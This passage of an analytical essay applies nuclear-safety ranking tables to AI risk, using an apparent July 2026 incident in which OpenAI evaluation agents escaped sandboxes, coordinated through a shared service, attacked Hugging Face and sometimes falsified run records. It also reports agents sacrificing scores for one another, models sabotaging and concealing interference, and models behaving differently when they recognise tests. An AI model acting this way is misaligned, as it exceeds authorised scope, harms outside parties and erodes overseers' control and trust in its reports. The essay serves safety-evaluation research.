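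They brainstormed in two rounds, first among engineers from Hitachi-GE and Toshiba and then with outside experts. The final list had 1,047 phenomena, including 178 in the core. They marked eight of the 37 events in their timeline of the accident as assumptions, because the plant's records had gaps.

These engineers knew how the accident had ended. A year earlier they had compared their accident code with measurements from the plant and listed the code's faults, and they drew up the table partly to check that list. A table made after an accident can therefore guide later work, but it does not show whether anyone could have foreseen the accident.

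The procedure has also worked on subjects other than accidents. *Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* (2014) applied it to finding cracks in metal and argued that it could suit any event that can occur. The study's panel left out the inspectors' skill because it wanted to study only the physics. A table for the Hugging Face incident has to include people, since their decisions affected how long the agents kept going.

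### What happened in July

In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, without the safeguards of its public products, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which worked out how to communicate through a shared internal service. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended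 to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

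### The figure of merit, the phases and the components

The figure of merit here is the number of unauthorised actions on outside systems before containment. It is harder to measure than a temperature, because a single command may do nothing or may give access to a whole network. The counts of 41 workers and four repositories are partial measures of it.

As at Fukushima, the accident divides into four phases, and each needs something that a tester could measure at that stage:

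| Phase | Dates | Main events | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | May to 7 July | Agents in earlier runs leave one another notes and reach the internet | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
| Contact | 8 to 10 July | Agents set up a new message board and get out again | Agents in contact with one another |
| Outside action | 11 to 13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Unauthorised actions on outside systems |
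| Containment | 14 to 20 July | OpenAI notices, investigates and stops the runs | Time until every agent has stopped |

The boundaries are approximate. Agents had already taken a few unauthorised actions on Hugging Face's site in May, in unrelated work.

The system has five components: the model, the group of agents, the task and its scorer, the containment, and the human response. Four phases and five components make 20 cells. The trial table has ten rows, each with one rank for the whole incident, so it is much coarser than the Fukushima table.

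### Ten phenomena, ranked twice

The first pair of ranks relies on evidence that was public before 11 July. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked cyber capability and warned that a capable model might escape its sandbox. Specialists surveyed that year rated the monitoring of AI agents as highly important. In May, METR reported that agents often cheated on long tasks. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which is a machine-made summary of METR's report and so weaker evidence than the original.

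The second pair uses the August reports and the press coverage of them, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In each cell, importance comes first and knowledge second:

| Component | Phenomenon | Before 11 July | After the reports | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Cyber capability | High, partially known | High, partially known | None |
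| Model | Keeping to authorised scope | Medium, partially known | High, partially known | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and still joined (METR) |
| Model | Tampering with records of a run | Medium, partially known | Medium, partially known | None |
| Group | Coordination between agents | Low, unknown | High, partially known | About 700 agents attacked together (METR) |
| Group | Risking one's own score for the group | Not listed | Medium, unknown | Agents gave up their own chances to get information for others (METR) |
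| Task and scorer | Tasks that nobody can solve | Low, unknown | High, partially known | These tasks dominated the message board (OpenAI) |
| Task and scorer | Interest in the scorer | Low, partially known | High, partially known | It was the main apparent motive for the attack (METR) |
| Containment | Isolation from the internet | High, known | High, partially known | Agents got out again after a repair (OpenAI) |
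| Containment | Instructions and software around the model | Medium, partially known | High, partially known | They could change the behaviour more than 100-fold (OpenAI) |
| Human response | Delay in detection | High, unknown | High, partially known | Early alerts did not stop the runs (OpenAI; Axios) |

The ranks for cyber capability stay the same because developers already considered it dangerous and were still measuring it. The attack confirmed that the capability mattered. Before the attack, it was less clear how agents would use it.

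The scope row moves up because, in many cases, the agents' written reasoning rules out an innocent misunderstanding. METR found agents noting that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But these doubts rarely changed what agents did. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to.

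OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30 to 40%, but METR does not say when they made this estimate. A panel in June might have thought that unsolvable tasks could spoil a score but harm nobody. If it had seen the creators' estimate, it could have given the row a better knowledge rank.

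The knowledge rank for isolation goes down. "Known" seemed defensible because network controls are ordinary engineering that staff can inspect, although OpenAI's own warning about sandboxes was a reason for doubt. In early July, responders repaired one weakness and evaluations resumed, but within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. A table should allow a knowledge rank to fall when new evidence shows that engineers knew less than they thought.

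Tampering with records stays at medium. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but the ones it found were small trials, apparently aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, and they did little to prolong this incident. A future group that could hide its actions from investigators would justify a higher rank.

### A disputed motive

The evidence for the row on the scorer is the most disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for the benchmark's answers, and OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August. But METR concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

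METR's explanation fits the fact that agents had worked out the benchmark's expected answers within hours of making contact. They had read the benchmark's published paper, and took it to mean that a scorer would examine the record of each run and reject any answer reached in the wrong way. They attacked an outside company partly to get round this check. According to METR, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

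The numbers behind METR's conclusion are less certain. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, made these classifications. METR had no time to check them in detail and could not rule out that the model had misled it. The scorer's importance rank could drop to medium if a better analysis supported OpenAI's explanation.

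### Too many high ranks

Three of the ten phenomena rank high in importance before the incident, and eight do afterwards. A table in which nearly everything ranks high doesn't help much in choosing a test. So many phenomena rank high in the trial table because most of its rows came from reading about what went wrong.

A rough formula helps to separate them:

unauthorised actions ≈ *n* × *p* × *r* × *t*

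Here *n* is the number of agents with a way out, *p* is the share that use it, *r* is the number of unauthorised actions each of those agents takes per day, and *t* is the number of days until someone stops them. Halving any of the four halves the total, so they are equally important in this sense, and the priority for testing depends on how uncertain each one is.

Because the quantities multiply, it is easier to add up the uncertainties of their logarithms. Suppose, as an illustration, that a typical error is a factor of 2 for *n* and for *t*, 3 for *r* and 10 for *p*, and that the errors are independent. Then

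variance of ln(actions) ≈ (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)² ≈ 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 5.3 = 7.5

The share of agents that use the way out accounts for about 70% of the uncertainty. That share reflects a disposition, which is affected by scope, unsolvable tasks, the scorer and the surrounding instructions, all of which have rows in the table. A factor of 10 is not too large, given that OpenAI found a change of more than 100-fold between two set-ups.

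Coordination fits the formula badly because it affects several terms at once. One agent's discovery gives others a way out, agents use the messages to recruit others, and dividing the work lets each do more. The errors in those terms are therefore not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated sum.

Shortening the delay in detection would stop the runs sooner, which reduces the total whatever the agents' motives are, including motives that nobody has listed. The other rows lack this advantage. A planner who had only the earlier ranks would also have put this row first, because it was the only one ranked "high" for importance and "unknown" for knowledge.

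### Three isolated tests

Three of the rows could become separate-effects tests as follows. Any "outside company" is a simulation on a closed network:

| Row | Held fixed | Changed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the scorer | Model, unsolvable task, tools, working time, simulated company | Whether the agent gets a full description of the scorer | Share of runs that enter the company, and whether they open files about the scorer or about solutions first |
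| Coordination between agents | Model, tasks, number of agents, working time, simulated company | Whether agents can read one another's messages | Share of groups that enter the company, and how many agents in each take part |
| Delay in detection | Recorded activity from a past incident, alarms, number of staff on duty | Whether staff must pause a run that they can't explain | Time from the first suspicious entry to the order to stop |

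The first test addresses the dispute over the agents' motive. If METR is right, agents that already know how the scorer works should have less reason to break in. If OpenAI's explanation is better, describing the scorer to the agents should make little difference, and they should still try to get the solutions.

The test would need many runs. At most about 3.5% of the agents launched in July joined the attack, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. At a rate of 3%, 500 runs would produce only about 15 break-ins. If 60% of those had one motive and 30% had the other, the counts would be about nine and five, a difference that could easily be chance. With 5,000 runs, the counts would be about 90 and 45.

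In the coordination test, the unit that counts is the group. Agents that read the same messages will tend to act alike, so 20 groups of 20 agents give much less information than 400 separate agents. The usual correction for groups of 20 is

effective number of agents = 400 / (1 + 19ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 agents are worth about 38 independent ones. An experimenter could also run a cheaper version with one agent and a scripted invitation from a supposed peer. This would measure how readily an agent joins, though not how a group forms.

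The third test covers how people respond to an alert. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI's agents kept working, with interruptions, for another 23 days. The alarm worked and the delay came from the decision that followed, so a test that recorded only whether the alarm went off would have counted this as a pass.

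OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Replaying old activity to staff who don't know it is a drill would test whether they can do this within an hour. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but its engineers made the estimate after they knew what to look for.

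### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently in a test because its input includes any signs that it is being tested, whereas steam in a test rig behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025 found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they reason that they are being tested. Good behaviour in an isolated test may therefore overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere.

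A panel can't assume that when a model recognises a test, the result is always biased in the same direction. A model may be more careful if it recognises a test of its behaviour, but a test of its ability may give it a reason to cheat. The July agents knew they were in an evaluation, since they studied its paper and reasoned at length about its scorer, and they attacked a real company anyway.

One response is to give the model's recognition of tests its own row in the table. Testers could present the same situation with stronger and weaker signs of being a test, measure how the behaviour changes, and compare the results with records of ordinary use. Those records are the nearest equivalent to the full-size downcomer rig, but they cover only situations that have already occurred. Testers can't use them to determine what a model would do with an opportunity it hasn't yet had.

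A behaviour's rank can also depend on the instructions and software the model runs with. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. Naming the setting beside each rank would help, as with the burnup range for fuel, but each behaviour would then need tests in several settings, and some of those tests would need many more runs. If a behaviour occurs in 3% of research runs and 0.03% of product runs, a tester who samples 1,000 product runs has only about a 26% chance of seeing it at least once.

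### When a new model arrives

A knowledge rank for a model's disposition can become outdated when the model changes, whereas a good measurement of how water boils stays valid. The internal model behind most of the attack was about the same size as the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents. Testing only the public model would have given weak grounds for predicting what the internal model would do.

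The rank can even change during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that the model probed beyond the task more often as training went on, and in some cases earned a reward for it. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. Results from a test halfway through that run would have been reassuring but soon out of date.

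For each new model, a panel could deal with this by keeping the importance rank and resetting the knowledge rank to "unknown" until someone repeats the test. Repeating a test is far easier with AI models than in nuclear engineering, where the first phase of the cable-fire tests took almost two years. A developer can rerun an automated test on each new version of a model.

Some rows also stay valid longer than others as models change. How quickly staff stop a suspicious run depends on the developer's rules and habits, and whether a benchmark contains unsolvable tasks does not depend on the model at all. Isolation depends partly on the model, because the same barrier may hold against one model and fail against the next.

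### When the phenomenon needs a group

No test of a single agent could have shown agents recruiting one another. At most about 6% of the agents launched in July used the message board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The same models could look fairly safe or very dangerous depending on whether agents could read the board. (The two groups also differed in other ways, since agents with impossible tasks were more likely to go looking for help.)

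Some of the behaviour makes no sense for an agent acting alone. METR describes agents that agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own results, because the outcome would help others cheat. Other agents sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. The row is marked "not listed" before the incident because a panel might have thought of agents collaborating, which already had a broad heading, without thinking of agents sacrificing their own scores to help others.

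Nuclear engineers would use integral tests for this, but scale is again a difficulty. The main message board had 53 agents within three hours, but tens of thousands were running, so a trial with 20 agents might never produce a board. Experimenters could supply a board and watch what the agents do with it, but they would then learn nothing about how often boards arise.

The results are also much harder to interpret than a thermocouple reading from a reactor test. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, largely to have AI agents read some 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time.

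### The advantage of hindsight

The column headed "Before 11 July" is not a real forecast, because its author knew how the incident ended and chose the rows accordingly. A real panel in June might have listed a hundred other phenomena, including theft of a model or misuse by an employee, and ranked several of them above anything here. The low ranks may also be unfair to such a panel, since they make the later changes look more dramatic. One of METR's investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident", which suggests that it surprised at least some specialists but does not show what they would have written in a table.

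The evidence for the second column has its own limits. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove confidential details from METR's report. METR acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

The cut-off date also matters less than who had the evidence. OpenAI didn't publish the events of May and June until August, so they can't count towards the earlier ranks. But on about 26 May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A month later, responders saw a board in use during an evaluation. OpenAI says that in early July the significance of this communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. An internal panel that had heard from both groups could have ranked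 coordination at least medium before the attack began, while an outside panel with only public documents had little reason to.

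## Ways to find what a list has left out

A panel that meets before an accident lacks the hindsight used to make the trial table for July 2026, but it can look for gaps in its list. It can use the overlap between independent lists to estimate how many items are missing, derive the entries from theory, search the system without a list, or reserve money for surprises. None of these methods finds everything, but they miss different things.

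### Counting what two lists share

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. Software engineers have used this technique, capture–recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two panels' lists of phenomena can serve as the two catches:

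estimated total = (items on list 1 × items on list 2) / items on both lists

Suppose one panel lists 30 phenomena, another lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second panel found 18 of the first panel's 30 items, or 60%, so its own 24 items are probably about 60% of the total. That gives an estimated total of 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the panels have named 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four are missing.

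The estimated total depends on which entries count as the same, and panels often group phenomena differently. If a lenient reader finds 20 matches between these lists, the estimated total is 36, with two items missing from both. A strict reader who finds 15 matches would estimate a total of 48, with nine missing.

The formula also assumes that the panels work independently and that every phenomenon is equally easy to find. If both panels relied on the same experiments, there might be, for example, ten more phenomena that neither could have thought of. The estimate would still be 40, because the lists wouldn't change, but the true total would be 50, with 14 items missing instead of four.

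Even if every phenomenon has some chance of being listed, the estimate will be too low when some are harder to think of than others. Suppose there are 30 obvious phenomena, each of which a panel has a 90% chance of listing, and 30 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Two independent panels will each list about 30 phenomena, and about 25 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 37, which is only one or two more than the panels have named between them, when the true total is 60. Two panels can therefore agree closely just because they both listed the obvious phenomena.

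Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, measured how far this goes wrong in practice. They used data from experiments in which professionals at a NASA centre read eight documents describing what a piece of software should do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight readers. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of a given size and compared the estimates with the true totals:

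| What the estimate allows for | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | −36% | −28% |
| Some inspectors find more than others | −45% | −34% |
| Some defects are harder to find than others | −52% | −28% |

A typical error of more than 20% was considered too large to be practical, and no method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, methods that allowed for hard-to-find defects did best. Some of these methods were closer to the truth on average but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high, including one with three inspectors that was 15 times the true total.

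Since the estimates were mostly too low, an obvious remedy is to scale them up. If past estimates were typically 52% too low, the analyst multiplies the next one by 1/0.48, or about 2.1. Briand and colleagues tried this, but it didn't work for individual documents. Estimates that had been far too low often remained so after correction, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

Savannah River had three panels, one fewer than this standard requires. But the members of a single panel can write separate lists before they meet, so a panel of seven can supply seven lists with little extra work. The estimate of missing items would still be too low if the members shared the same training, so it is best treated as a minimum. This means a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

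A sponsor can also test whether the panel finds something the sponsor already knows about. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial faults in software and counting how many the testers found. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. For a ranking table, the sponsor could instead check whether the panel lists a real effect that experimenters have found but not yet published. The team that discovered emergent misalignment did something similar when it asked researchers to predict its result, though it had only one effect to ask about.

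### Deriving the list from conservation laws

In physics, an engineer can partly check a list without asking another expert. Mass and energy don't disappear, and momentum changes only when a force acts, so whatever changes inside a volume must have crossed its boundary or arisen inside it. Novak Zuber, who also worked on the CSAU method, built a procedure called hierarchical scaling on this principle. The engineer divides the plant into systems, the systems into smaller volumes, and the contents of each volume into materials and phases, such as water and steam. For each part, the engineer writes a balance for mass, momentum and energy:

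rate of change = amount carried in − amount carried out + transfers across the other boundaries + anything produced inside

Pairing each balance with each boundary gives a grid of possible entries. If a body of water touches an inlet, an outlet, a metal wall and a layer of steam, it has four boundaries and three balances, which makes 12 places to look for a transfer. Some are trivial, since no water passes through solid metal, but the engineer has to rule each one out and therefore has to consider the wall, which a panel that only brainstorms could overlook.

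The balances also help to rank the entries. Suppose the water holds 1,000 MJ of heat. The fuel adds 20 MW, escaping steam removes 30 MW, and the hot wall adds 1 MW. Dividing each rate by the stored heat gives the fraction of that heat added or removed per second, which is 0.02 for the fuel, 0.03 for the steam and 0.001 for the wall. Over a phase of 20 seconds, these fractions come to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.02, so the wall can rank low. Over 500 seconds, the wall alone would contribute 0.5, and a low rank would be wrong. Zuber (1999), in *A General Method for Scaling and Analyzing Transport Processes*, calls the principle "equal fractional change". An experimenter can use it to design a small facility by choosing conditions that give the same fractions as the full-size plant.

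Measurements can then reveal an omission directly. In this example, the listed transfers should cool the water at 9 MW. If instruments show it losing heat at only 4 MW, something not on the list is adding 5 MW, such as heat flowing back from a steam generator. The check can miss omissions if two of them cancel out or if the gap is smaller than the measurement error.

A balance shows that a transfer exists but not everything that controls it. The momentum balance for water passing through a sump screen includes the resistance of the debris, so a panel using this method would have listed that resistance. But the panel could not have learned from this balance that dissolved calcium could turn into a solid and raise the resistance. A separate calcium balance might have revealed this, but someone would first have had to think of tracking calcium. The method is therefore better for finding missing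 pathways than missing mechanisms.

Zuber offered his method for biology, ecology and economics as well as physics. Ecologists can count animals and economists can count money, so their totals must also add up. No known theory provides such a total for an AI model's dispositions. A model can become more deceptive without becoming less of anything else, so leaving a disposition off the list doesn't make any total come out wrong.

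Theories of AI behaviour can still suggest entries. For example, Evans used the idea that a model plays a character to explain emergent misalignment, and Anthropic has also discussed this idea. A panel could ask what kind of character would write the replies in each training dataset. By asking this, it might well have thought to test a model trained on insecure code for broader malice. But the panel has no way to tell when it has considered enough characters.

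In an AI model, the nearest thing to an unexplained remainder is the part of its internal activity that a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers can measure this part, but even if it is small, it might control an important behaviour. In a heat balance, by contrast, a gap of 5 MW limits how wrong the temperature can be.

The approach transfers better to the computers around the model. Data that leaves a sandbox over a network has to use some connection, and a run that nobody approved has to use computing time. Engineers can list every connection and check whether known activity accounts for all the recorded traffic and computing time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared internal service. A complete list of the services that more than one agent could write to would have included it, even if nobody had imagined agents cooperating.

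### Searching without a list

Automated audits of AI models come closer to an open search. In Anthropic's audit tool *Petri* (2025), an auditor model simulates a situation, including the users and software in it, and adapts to what the model under test does. Another model, the judge, then scores the conversation on 36 scales, including a catch-all for "misaligned behavior".

In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 short instructions, each describing a situation to simulate. Five models took turns as auditor, which gave 555 conversations per tested model. The same five models judged every conversation, which gave 2,775 sets of scores per tested model. The audits found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

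Petri depends on a list too, the 111 instructions that people wrote. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations. Petri is still an improvement on a table of behaviours, because a model can do something unexpected in a listed situation.

The judge can miss subtle misalignment and flag harmless behaviour. When the same judge scored a set of conversations twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically only 0.75 to 0.85. Most of the judge's flags can be false when real failures are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a real failure, and that the judge catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the others. Someone then has to read 29 flagged conversations, about 20 of which are false alarms.

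The tested models can also cause false alarms. Some tried to report their simulated employers for acts that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or clean water in the ocean. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were partly playing a role in a story. If so, the tendency is real but might not appear in an ordinary office.

Bloom, a related tool, measures a behaviour that the researcher has already named, so it isn't open-ended (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and colleagues used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours. To check it, they instructed models to show ten different quirks, and Bloom could tell nine of them from the unmodified model. The unmodified model turned out to show the tenth quirk, self-promotion, just as often. Scores from the best judge had a correlation of 0.86 with human labels on 40 conversations. Gupta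 and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to find out how common it is, much as the sump researchers followed their whole-system tests with narrower ones.

Much of the work since then has tried to make the simulations more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations, rewrote the old ones and used a classifier to reject implausible moves by the auditor. Together, the rewriting and the classifier made Claude models less likely to remark that they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer unrequested actions, partly because the opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that some models missed them. A tester who saw only the scores could have mistaken this for better behaviour.

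Two later methods draw more on real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes audits that run inside the coding software that customers use, such as Claude Code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that each start from the transcript of a real coding session, chosen without any sign of misbehaviour. Starting from a real session reduces the influence of the researchers' ideas, because a user unconnected with the audit created the situation.

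The audits have found behaviours that earlier lists didn't spell out. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to explore simulated workplaces and reported four new kinds of failure. In one scenario, a model working in an AI laboratory objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In another scenario, models coached people to disclose confidential information.

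These findings mostly fit existing headings, such as sabotage and whistleblowing, and the researchers had thought of the scenarios themselves. The published accounts of these audits contain nothing as far from existing headings as emergent misalignment was in 2025.

Low rates also need careful interpretation. Ten of the twelve models in the laboratory scenario showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs each, but a model that covertly sabotages 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing none in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they refined the scenario mainly on two models, so the others may have low rates only because the researchers hadn't found the version that would provoke them.

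Researchers can test a search by planting behaviours for it to find, as Mills did with software faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. Audit success rates varied greatly with the training method, and behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations. An audit's success rate on planted behaviours therefore doesn't show how many naturally occurring ones it would find.

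Most of these methods replace a list of behaviours with something else that people have to supply:

| Method | What people still supply |
|---|---|
| Petri | Situations to simulate |
| Bloom | The behaviour to measure |
| Continuation audits | Real transcripts, and a standard for judging what the model does next |
| Abstractive red-teaming, a search for types of question that make a model break character | A description of the character the model should have |
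| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | A small, fixed set of training examples |

The last method looks the most promising for unknown behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that light finetuning can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the tester doesn't know what triggers it and the training examples don't closely resemble it. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and the paper calls for comparisons with other methods. Someone would also have to recognise the behaviour as a problem once it appeared.

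### Keeping money back for surprises

A panel can also accept that its list is incomplete and reserve part of the test budget for work that doesn't depend on the list, such as whole-system trials and investigating incident reports. Calculation alone can't determine the size of the reserve. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, distinguish ordinary uncertainty from ignorance, where people don't know which mechanisms or outcomes are relevant and so can't give even a plausible range. The panel can at least start from past experience.

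Suppose a developer reviews its last 20 serious problems and finds that five had no row in the table at the time. A quarter of the budget would then be a reasonable first guess, though a rough one, because with only 20 cases the long-run proportion could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

Whole-system trials give a second estimate of how much is missing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, phenomena A and B led analysts to report a standard deviation of 41 K, but the unlisted phenomenon C raised the true figure to 65 K. If the analysts predicted the results of a series of varied whole-system tests and typically missed by 65 K, they could infer that about 2,500 K² of variance, or 60% of the total, came from something missing or badly underrated. With a standard statistical check, five tests would reveal the discrepancy only about half the time, and 20 tests about nine times in ten.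 An AI developer could do the same by writing down, before each trial, how often it expects the model to exceed its instructions, then comparing that prediction with the result.

The share held in reserve should also grow as the main rows are tested. Once a perfect test has removed B's uncertainty, the only listed item left is A, which contributes 100 K², while C still contributes 2,500 K².

Capture–recapture can help a developer decide when to stop a particular search. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a system that treats successive batches of bug reports from members of the public as catches and keeps updating its estimate of the total number of bugs. A developer could apply the same method to the failures that separate audit teams find. If a new team mostly repeats what earlier ones reported, the money may be better spent on a different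 kind of search. Many failures could still remain, since the teams may all be missing the same ones.

A reserve is of little use if its findings never reach the table. The panel should agree in advance on what will reopen it, because people under pressure can usually find a reason to treat a surprise as a one-off. Some possible rules are:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A whole-system result falls outside the predicted range | Look for a missing row before adjusting the existing ones |
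| An incident fits no row | Add a row, ranked high and unknown until someone has studied it |
| A low-ranked item contributes to an incident | Rank it again, along with other items ranked low for the same reason |
| A new model or use goes beyond the tested range | Mark the affected knowledge ranks as unknown |

Some of these alarms will be false. If the predicted range is meant to contain 95% of results, one trial in 20 will fall outside it by chance, so a programme of 40 trials a year would reopen the table unnecessarily about twice a year. This adds little work if reopening the table means a short meeting rather than a new panel.

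The main objection to whole-system trials is that they show only what happens under the conditions tried, which in the sump tests were five sets of conditions. If an AI agent completes 1,000 runs without a failure, this suggests that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of similar runs, but gives no such limit for a different task or set of tools. The work on conditional misalignment found that changing only the format of the answer can bring out a behaviour that plain questions almost never reveal.

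Varying the conditions systematically helps more than repeating the same trial. Suppose an agent's surroundings differ in six ways, each with two settings, such as whether it has internet access and whether other agents are present. There are 64 combinations, but six well-chosen ones include every pair of settings at least once, though not every combination of three.

That design still covers only the six listed conditions. Incident reports can reveal others because they come from conditions that no tester chose, and Anthropic recommends real incidents as a source of new situations for Petri. But these reports arrive only after a failure, so some of the reserve should go to investigating near misses too. For example, an agent that tries a blocked connection and gives up has done no damage, but it may have revealed a condition that the next trial should include.
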